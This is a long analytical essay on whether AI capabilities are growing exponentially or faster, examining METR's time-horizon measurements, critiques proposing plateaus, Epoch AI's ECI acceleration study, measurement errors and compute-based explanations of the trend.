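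A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours may succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In the second stage, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the AI's release date, and draws the best straight line through the models that were at the frontier when they came out:

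log₂ h = a + b·d

If d is the release date in years, the line rises by b doublings a year and the doubling time is 1/b years. For example, on METR's first task suite, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of 138 minutes. That is 4.7 doublings in 877 days, or one every 188 days. The first stage doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian stress, so METR's method doesn't force the horizons to follow an exponential.

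### The seven-month doubling and the faster recent pace

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2 came out. An exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola or a linear increase in hours. With models from later in 2025 included, the exponential fit had an R² of 0.98, so release date accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

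An R² that high shows that horizons have grown enormously and fairly steadily, but it is a weak test of the curve's shape. Suppose the growth rate had risen steadily over the whole period to twice its starting value. Growth would have been clearly superexponential, with the doubling time falling by half, but a straight line fitted to the logarithms of evenly spaced, error-free measurements would still have an R² of 0.993.

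In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that were eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. The doubling time now depended heavily on the start date of the fit.

| Models included | Doubling time, first suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days (with the old estimates for models before 2023) |
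| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

If the horizon doubles every 196 days, it grows 3.6-fold in a year. If it doubles every 89 days, it grows 17-fold. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates the recent pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

On both suites, the doubling time gets shorter as the start date of the fit moves later, which looks like superexponential growth or a break in the trend. But the later fits use very few models. Time Horizon 1.1 covered only 11 frontier models in all, and METR gives no confidence interval for the 89-day estimate.

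The estimated doubling time also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Part of the faster pace since 2023 came from revised scores for old models. On the new suite, the scores of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11 percent. Repeating the two-model calculation with the new scores gives a doubling every 148 days instead of every 188, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but it considers the new suite better overall.

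### The case for a plateau

In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR's data supported a slowdown at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons themselves, instead of their logarithms, for 15 frontier models from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, so growth in minutes per month had already peaked. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

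Ge and colleagues also fitted a more elaborate model, in which an AI's horizon depends on the quality of its base model multiplied by the quality of its reasoning, each following its own S-curve. The base-model curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to pass its own in June 2026. According to this model, reasoning sustained growth just as base models were levelling off, and growth will end without another breakthrough of the same size. Ge and colleagues present this as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and they also call continued exponential growth plausible.

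The contrast between 27 and 340 is much weaker evidence than it looks. Squared error in minutes depends almost entirely on the newest models, whose horizons are much longer. A curve that misses GPT-4's 5.4 minutes by half adds 7 to the total squared error, while one that misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by a tenth adds 299. A curve could be wrong about GPT-2 by a factor of ten and add almost nothing. METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm, where a miss by half counts the same in 2019 as in 2025, so comparing curves by squared error in minutes puts it at a disadvantage.

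The S-curve also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they scored both curves on the same points used to fit them, and that they fitted the two curves by minimising different losses.

Later models provide a fairer test, but Ge and colleagues do not state their curve's ceiling, so it has to be estimated. A logistic curve reaches exactly half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for this curve is in early June 2025. In METR's data at the time, o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 94 minutes and Grok 4 (July 2025) had a horizon of 109 minutes. The fitted curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes in early June, which puts its ceiling at roughly 200 minutes.

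The table checks this estimate with a logistic curve that has the published inflection date, a ceiling of 210 minutes and an initial growth rate of 0.95 percent a day.

| Model | Release | Measured horizon (minutes) | Reconstructed curve (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 58 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 80 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 135 |
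| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 | 174 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 175 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 719 | 191 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | at least 960 | about 200 |

The curve runs close to the first five models, which were in the sample, but far from the last three, which were outside it. Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the sample, and METR had published its horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes about seven weeks before the date on the paper. That result alone would have been weak evidence against the curve, since its interval ran from under two hours to 21 hours. Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence because its 95 percent interval starts at 5.3 hours, well above the curve's ceiling.

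However, METR measured Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the newer suite, where some models score higher. If the ceiling rose by as much as GPT-5's score did, it would be about 5.4 hours, at the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's score would still be about three times that ceiling.

These results count against a plateau at three hours, but they don't rule out a plateau at some higher level. Anyone can refit the curve with a higher ceiling each time a new model exceeds the old one. METR gives this flexibility as a reason not to use logistic fits. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. METR adds that it has seen no sign that growth in horizons is slowing.

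Ge and colleagues' two-part model is harder to test because its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, and by then METR's suite could no longer measure the strongest models.

### Four trends that fit equally well

The data are no better at separating exponential from superexponential growth. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) replaced METR's two stages with a single Bayesian model that estimates task difficulty and the trend in ability together. The model is a form of item response theory in which ability follows a chosen curve over time. A linear trend in ability again means an exponential trend in task length in hours.

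Moss fitted four curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data, with models up to GPT-5.2. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss treats as a tie, but their forecasts were far apart. The table gives the mean date at which each curve reaches a horizon of one month and of 125 years, a level used in forecasts of fully automated coding. The ranges are 95 percent credible intervals, which assume the chosen curve is correct.

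| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

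The linear and quadratic trends agree over the range of the data, then separate slowly at first and faster later. Their predicted dates are 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. The linear trend has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's estimate. But that interval doesn't account for the possibility that growth isn't exponential, which matters more to the long-range forecast than where the doubling time falls within the interval.

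Moss's results count against a gradual slowdown with no ceiling, because the power law can bend in either direction and the fit favoured superexponential growth. They don't count against a ceiling, since the saturating curve fitted about as well as the rest. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from Moss's prior assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

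One of the METR researchers who replied in the comments pointed out that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that the linear trend and a power law slightly steeper than linear would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted all four curves to the longer series. Their scores were even closer together, differing by at most about 3 points, but the early models added a visible kink to the data that no single smooth curve fit well.

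Moss and the METR researcher discussed at greater length Moss's claim that METR overstates 80 percent horizons about tenfold. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. An AI may have an 80 percent chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length but a much lower chance on one picked at random, because the hard tasks pull the average down more than the easy ones raise it. Moss believed METR's horizons were for tasks of average difficulty. The METR researcher answered that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, including the hard ones, so its horizons are closer to those for tasks picked at random. Moss acknowledged having described METR's method incorrectly.

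Moss's 80 percent horizons were still much lower than METR's. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model and found 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss had treated guessed task lengths as if they were measured, so that errors in the guesses looked like real differences in difficulty.

The dispute affects the trend's level more than its shape. A tenfold error in every horizon would shift the trend by 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at Moss's doubling time. In Moss's forecasts, switching from one kind of 80 percent horizon to the other delays the crossing dates by 10 to 20 months.

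### Errors in the horizons themselves

People who fit these curves usually treat each horizon as a known number, but the horizons of the strongest models are very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and does not take the 12 hours literally. At one doubling every 131 days, that interval covers 16 months of progress.

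The interval is so wide mainly because the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. To locate the task length at which an AI's success falls to 50 percent, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that, and for Opus 4.6 it had few longer ones. The critique *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models it discussed, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably. By February 2026, a progress report from METR (2026) was describing even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. The warning about horizons above 16 hours followed in May, when METR added Mythos Preview.

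METR's note on modelling assumptions estimates how much each source of error could matter.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50 percent horizon of recent models |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Down by up to 35 percent |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | Down 40 percent for Opus 4.6, usually within 5 to 10 percent for others |
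| Errors in human times | Down perhaps 30 percent for the strongest models, but anywhere from 0 to 60 |

Without the public tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR believes the high scores are legitimate. METR cites this as an example of how much a few tasks can affect an estimate.

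AIs occasionally fail very easy tasks, and these failures can inflate their horizons. The logistic formula treats such failures as nearly impossible, so the fit flattens the whole curve to accommodate them, and a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance had strictly improved. Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's code also flattened every curve by penalising steep slopes, which inflated the horizons of the strongest models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the first published figure for Opus 4.6 had been about 14.5 hours.

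Errors in the human times are harder to fix. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 percent of the tasks have lengths based on an expert's estimate instead of valid timings, and the share is much higher among long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It found that about 80 percent of expert estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and that 80 percent of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three.

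Random errors of this size can inflate the horizons. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high, so an AI that solves them gets too much credit. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This rough method suggested reducing the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 25 to 40 percent. METR found no substantial effect for models before Opus 4.5.

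An error that grows towards the end of a series can change its apparent shape. GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 are about 7.7 doublings apart, so cutting the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 30 percent removes only half a doubling, or a fifteenth of the growth. But Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are only 1.3 doublings apart, so the same cut removes about two fifths of the gain between them if the figure for Opus 4.5 is unchanged. The overall doubling time is therefore much more reliable than any bend in the last few points.

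*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November 2026, supports the first half of that conclusion. It carried the uncertainty in human times through to the horizons and the trend, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less stable: counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

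ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might affect the trend. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than an ordinary expert would need, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a widening gap between benchmarks and real work, which would instead make the chart overstate growth.

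### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

METR's published series on the old suite ended with Mythos Preview in May 2026. On 20 November METR released new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

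Progress has continued along an exponential on tasks that a program can score. This is the first evidence from METR that bears on the period after July 2026, when the two-part model of Ge and colleagues begins to level off, and it counts against that model. It barely distinguishes exponential from mildly superexponential growth, and relying on estimated human times is a bigger problem for longer tasks.

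Results were much weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked AIs to design new evaluations, and its researchers considered none of them useful. AIs also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In earlier work by METR, success rates were substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that AIs fell short on them. The familiar doubling times come from tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, which are also the tasks companies can most easily train AIs on by rewarding success.

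## Testing several capability measures for a change of pace

METR's data alone cannot show whether time horizons are growing exponentially or faster. It is easier to test whether the pace of progress changed at all, and whether it changed on more than one measure. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested this on four measures and found that progress on three of them sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared.

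### Four measures and eight curves

Two of the measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two using item response theory. One is a mathematics index based on individual questions from MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena. The other is based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code, without external tools. The four measures overlap because the ECI also uses WeirdML and some of the mathematics benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measures.

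Epoch AI prepared each data set in four ways. The first version kept only models that beat every earlier model when they came out. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The third recorded the best score available on each day, so it rises in steps. The fourth replaced those steps with straight lines between records. Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each version, measuring time, t, in years since the first observation.

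| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | One constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A possible jump and a possible change of slope |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with a single break | A break only if it improves the fit enough to justify the extra parameters |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c·ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
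| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | Pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score reaches infinity at date t₀ |

None of the smooth curves can bend downwards, because Epoch AI restricted the log-augmented and quadratic curves to c ≥ 0 and the power law to p > 1. The study could therefore detect an acceleration, but its candidates included no S-curve or other gradual slowdown.

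### Predicting results the curves have not seen

A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always fits existing data better, even when the extra flexibility only captures noise. Suppose ability rises by exactly 10 points a year from zero, and slightly inaccurate tests give 1, 9 and 21 in years 0, 1 and 2. A quadratic passes through all three scores exactly, while the best straight line misses one of them by 1.3 points. But despite its perfect fit, the quadratic gives a worse forecast for year 3, when true ability is 30. It predicts 37, while the straight line predicts 30.3.

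Epoch AI used expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates forecasting. It fitted each curve to the data up to an early cutoff and measured how far the curve's predictions fell from the later results. It then added one observation, refitted the curve, measured the error again, and so on. The first cutoff was June 2024 for the ECI, January 2024 for METR's horizons, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

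The main score was the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error) on results from the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI chose this window in advance, as a compromise between a serious forecasting test and the short span of the data. It also calculated errors for the next point alone and for windows of 3, 9 and 12 months.

With so few models, one unusual result could determine which curve performs best. Epoch AI checked this by removing each observation in turn, or each consecutive tenth of the data in the daily versions. It included a curve in the "best-performing" set if the curve outperformed the overall best one in at least 5 percent of these trials. Epoch AI calls this an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

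Cross-validation doesn't remove all hindsight. Nobody could have fitted a separate line to reasoning models in June 2024, because the first ones came out that September. Epoch AI included the split in 2026, when the importance of reasoning models was already obvious. The test shows that the two lines predict well once both kinds of model exist, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have forecast the break.

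### A jump and a steeper slope

The reasoning split, which gives reasoning models their own line, did best across the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher than other models of the time, and their line was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves also predicted each measure well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The evidence for some acceleration was therefore much stronger than the evidence for a particular shape. The main conclusions held for all four versions of the data.

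"Reasoning" is a convenient label for several changes that happened within a few months. Companies began using more computation when models answer questions, relying more on reinforcement learning, and training models to write out long chains of reasoning. The timing alone can't show which mattered most.

Epoch AI's September 2026 data also show a jump in ECI scores. When o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at about 132.6. The difference of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old pace of 6 points a year, or four months at the new pace of 14.

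An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, with the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. That doesn't have to mean anything important happened in April. The two lines from the September data meet in early February 2024 when extended backwards, so a bent line with no jump has to bend before reasoning models arrive to reach their level. The earlier analysis also used scores back to December 2021, which Epoch AI considers very uncertain. Starting with GPT-4 instead leaves out the rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which probably explains part of the difference between 8 and 6 points a year.

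A single straight line gave the best predictions for WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts WeirdML scores into time horizons, measured in human working time, and finds that they doubled about every five months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimates for individual models suggest a jump but no faster growth afterward. From GPT-4 (June 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), the horizon rose from 24 minutes to 1.9 hours, doubling about every 5.3 months. Three months later o1-preview, a reasoning model, reached 6.2 hours. From there to Opus 4.6, at 37.7 hours in February 2026, the doubling time was about 6.5 months. The evidence for a slowdown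 after the jump is weak, since the uncertainty interval for GPT-4 alone runs from 4 to 51 minutes. If the pattern is real, reasoning gave models a one-time gain on these problems and left the later pace about the same.

### How steady the pace has been since 2024

On the figures in Epoch AI's September table, the public frontier sped up once and then held a steady pace until at least June 2026. After the break, reasoning models raised the ECI record from 136.6 (o1-mini) to 150.0 (GPT-5) in 329 days, or 14.8 points a year, and then to 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) in 306 days, or 14.9 points a year.

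But the near-perfect match depends on dividing the period at GPT-5. The next table keeps the same first and last models and changes only the dividing point.

| Dividing model | Points a year before | Points a year after | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 17.6 | 13.4 | 24 percent slower |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 14.8 | 14.9 | Almost none |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 12.8 | 18.2 | 42 percent faster |

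Moving the midpoint by six months, from o3 to GPT-5 Pro, turns a clear slowdown into a clear acceleration. o3 was 1.4 points above the line for reasoning models, and GPT-5 Pro was 2.2 points below it. An error in the midpoint raises one slope and lowers the other, so small departures from the trend look like large changes of pace. The fitted line is more reliable because it uses all 13 record-setting reasoning models, none of which is more than 2.2 points from it.

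The scores are also uncertain. The 90 percent intervals are 133.0 to 138.0 for o1-mini and 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5. GPT-5 has no interval because its score of 150 helps define the scale. Across these intervals, the slope from o1-mini to GPT-5 ranges from 13.3 to 18.9 points a year, and the slope from GPT-5 to Fable 5 ranges from 11.1 to 18.8. Both scores are unlikely to be off by that much at once, but the comparison can't rule out a moderate speedup or slowdown.

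### A single break or continuous acceleration

After a single break in the trend, the current slope is the best basis for a forecast, and forecasters can set aside earlier data. If progress is continuously accelerating, next year's gain will be larger than this year's, so extending the current slope gives too low a forecast. A single break and continuous acceleration can look alike over a few years, because a smooth curve can roughly fit data that contain a jump and a change in slope.

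A quadratic fitted by least squares to the 18 models that set ECI records from GPT-4 to Fable 5 is roughly 142.2 + 14.7u + 2.5u², where u is the number of years since mid-March 2025. For the 13 reasoning models, its root mean square error is 1.8 points, compared with 1.1 for the straight line. The table shows extrapolations of both.

| Date | Line for reasoning models | Quadratic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
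| June 2026 | 162.0 | 164.3 | 2.3 |
| November 2026 | 167.9 | 173.5 | 5.6 |
| June 2027 | 176.1 | 187.7 | 11.6 |
| June 2028 | 190.3 | 216.2 | 25.9 |

The line and the quadratic are close in June 2026, but the line is rising by 14 points a year and the quadratic by 21. By June 2028, they are 26 points apart. At roughly 5 points for each doubling of METR's time horizon, that gap is about five doublings, or a 36-fold difference in task length. An exponential or hyperbolic curve could diverge from the line even faster.

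A few new scores can quickly change which trend the data seem to support. On 1 September, the best public model in Epoch AI's data was Fable 5, at 162.5. The straight line had reached about 165 by then and the quadratic about 169, so progress appeared to be falling behind both. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra then reached 169 and that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, reached 174, which is 6 points above the straight line and almost exactly on the quadratic. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the pace is about 19 points a year.

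Fable 5.2's score is the best evidence so far of a second acceleration on the public ECI, but Bogaart and colleagues stress that it is one data point. Epoch AI's September projection gave a 90 percent interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for 12 November, and the score is just inside the upper limit. Even with no change of pace, about one new frontier model in twenty should score above such a limit by chance.

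The scale also changed slightly between September and November. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a switch to a new statistical method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average, though some moved more. Claude Opus 4.5 had a score of 150.0 in the September table and now has 152 on Epoch AI's model page, *Claude Opus 4.5*. GPT-6 Astra had a score of 166 when it first topped the index and 169 in November, a difference equal to about 11 weeks of progress at 14 points a year.

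The new method cannot use a score of exactly 100 percent, so it enters 99.9 percent instead. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9 percent corresponds to an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 percent corresponds to 22. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) identifies this choice as a weakness. The best results on FrontierMath's hardest tier and OTIS Mock AIME are now 100 percent, so the choice matters most for the strongest models, where a second acceleration would appear.

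If the steady pace continues, more models should soon fall back towards the straight line. By June 2027 the line and the quadratic will be nearly 12 points apart, more than the full width of the 90 percent interval Epoch AI projected for the start of that year. Another year of releases should therefore be enough to tell the two forecasts apart. It would not settle the question permanently, because a new training method could cause another break. A series of breaks, each leading to a steeper line, would amount to continuous acceleration over a decade.

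### Reasons to doubt the acceleration

Three of the four measures showed a faster pace, but they concentrate on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI companies have deliberately targeted both fields. Progress may not have sped up on work whose results are harder to check. WeirdML doesn't settle this question, because it is also a programming test.

Even within these fields, a general index can hide large differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that Astra first scored 166 overall, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software. The apparent pace of the frontier therefore depends partly on the mix of benchmarks.

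More frequent releases can also make progress look faster. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the leading model had changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

Suppose companies' best models improve by a steady 10 points a year. If companies release a new model once a year, the best public model is on average 5 points behind what they could release. If they release one every seven weeks, the average gap is 0.7 points. Moving from the first schedule to the second therefore adds about 4 points to the public record, even though the underlying pace hasn't changed. More frequent releases also create more chances for a lucky score to set a record.

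Closing this gap produces a one-time gain, so it can't explain a steeper slope that lasted the 21 months from o1-mini to Fable 5. Epoch AI also reduced the effect in one version of its data by drawing straight lines between records, and still found the acceleration.

GPT-4 is a bigger problem for the slope of 6 points a year. The non-reasoning line starts with it, and The Decoder calls it a genuine outlier at launch. A line through the other nine record-setting non-reasoning models, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, rises about 11 points a year. That would make the new slope only about 30 percent steeper than the old one, rather than more than twice as steep. GPT-4 arguably belongs in the fit, since no public model beat it for nearly a year and that slow period is part of the record. But the size of the change in slope depends heavily on this one model, although the jump is still about 5 points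 without it.

The ECI and METR's horizons may share a measurement artefact. Many new benchmarks for multi-step reasoning entered the ECI at about the time reasoning models arrived. METR tests models on all the tasks in its suite, but at around the same time the best models began to move from its short single-step tasks to longer ones, which probably separate models more sharply. The mathematics index has the same weakness as the ECI, because MATH Level 5 is its only major component from before 2024. Unlike more frequent releases, a lasting change in the kind of test could produce a lasting change in slope. Refitting the ECI using, for each model, only benchmarks that existed before its release could test for this.

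Changes in the tests can't easily explain the whole jump, because it also appears between models released at nearly the same time. DeepSeek released V3, which scores 133.1, in December 2024. Less than four weeks later it released R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, which scores 139.7. Reasoning training therefore produced a large gain on these benchmarks, though the gain might have been smaller on benchmarks with fewer multi-step problems.

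## Why progress might speed up, hold steady or slow down

The measurements are consistent with several shapes of progress, so forecasters also look at its causes. AI improves because developers spend more on computing power and find better ways to use it. The shape of the trend therefore depends on how fast those inputs grow, how much AI improves with each increase, and how much of the research AI takes over.

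### Straight lines from exponential inputs

AI developers have multiplied the resources behind their models year after year, yet the ECI has risen in straight lines. Diminishing returns can explain this. Suppose capability C depends on the logarithm of effective compute E, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms:

C = a·ln(E)

Each doubling of E then adds the same number of points, however large E already is. If E grows exponentially at rate g, so that E = E₀·e^(gt), the formula becomes

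C = a·ln(E₀) + a·g·t

Capability now rises in a straight line with slope a·g. If g halves, the slope halves, and progress slows without a jump or a plateau. Capability stops rising only if E stops growing.

The AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, is that the ECI will be linear in the logarithm of effective compute, though it could still curve upwards over time if AI speeds up research. The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 (far better than the best people at almost everything).

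METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives rough values for the growth of effective compute. It assumes that computing power, or compute, grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year in January 2026. A fivefold improvement means developers need a fifth as much compute to match the previous year's results. Together, these rates make effective compute grow 13-fold a year. If that growth accounts for the ECI's rise of 14 points a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 12.6 points. The table applies this figure to slower growth.

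| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly growth in software efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 5-fold | 13-fold | 14 |
| 2-fold | 5-fold | 10-fold | 12.6 |
| 1.25-fold | 5-fold | 6.3-fold | 10 |
| 1.25-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.1-fold | 6.2 |

If growth in compute fell to 25 percent a year and nothing else changed, the ECI would still gain 10 points a year. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, so software progress would probably slow as well. The last row is an example of this. At 5 ECI points per doubling, its time horizons would still grow exponentially, but they would double about every 10 months instead of every 4.

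### How long compute can keep growing

Both METR and the AI Futures Project expect growth in compute to slow in about 2029. METR's model assumes that compute doubles in 2030 and that yearly growth then falls gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. METR describes its near-term figures as consistent with Epoch AI's estimates. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* puts the slowdown in 2029 in the forecast behind *AI 2027*. Both dates are model inputs with no range given, so the slowdown could easily come a few years earlier or later.

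The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later and more detailed forecast, lists the likely limits as chip production, investment, energy and the supply of skilled staff. It also includes a calculation showing why spending can't grow at its recent pace for long. At the end of 2025, leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, and it was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, by the end of 2031. By then, either AI will have transformed the economy or revenue growth will have slowed.

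A limit on spending wouldn't stop growth in compute, because chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance. If returns to compute are logarithmic, developers who spent a constant amount each year would still make progress, but more slowly.

One slowdown could come well before 2029. Part of the recent acceleration may have come from reinforcement learning, which started as a tiny share of training compute and so could grow much faster than the total. Suppose its share starts at 1 percent, and it grows tenfold a year while total compute grows 2.6-fold. Its share rises to about 4 percent after one year, 15 percent after two and 57 percent after three. Once it takes up most of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total. This is why *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project,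 also thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two. The public ECI showed no sign of a slowdown by November 2026.

### A succession of S-curves

Logarithmic returns describe a single process with steadily growing inputs. Progress may instead come from a series of methods, each of which improves quickly and then runs out. Ge and colleagues, who fitted an S-curve to METR's data, also proved a theorem about this case. They multiply k logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, α apart (with α at least 2):

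f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ is the logistic function. The theorem puts bounds on f in three periods. Before the first curve begins to level off, f grows almost exactly like e^(kx). Between the first inflection point and the last, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²). On a logarithmic chart, this is an arch that flattens towards its top. After the last inflection point, f is at least a quarter of its ceiling, so it can at most quadruple.

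The proportional growth rate of a product is the sum of the proportional growth rates of its factors. For σ this rate is 1 − σ, so each method contributes nearly 1 well before its inflection point, one half at that point, and almost nothing well after it. With four methods and α = 4, the combined rate is 3.98 at time 0. It falls to 3.48, 2.50, 1.50 and 0.52 at the four inflection points, and to 0.02 one interval after the last. Growth looks roughly exponential over any short stretch, even though its proportional rate falls throughout.

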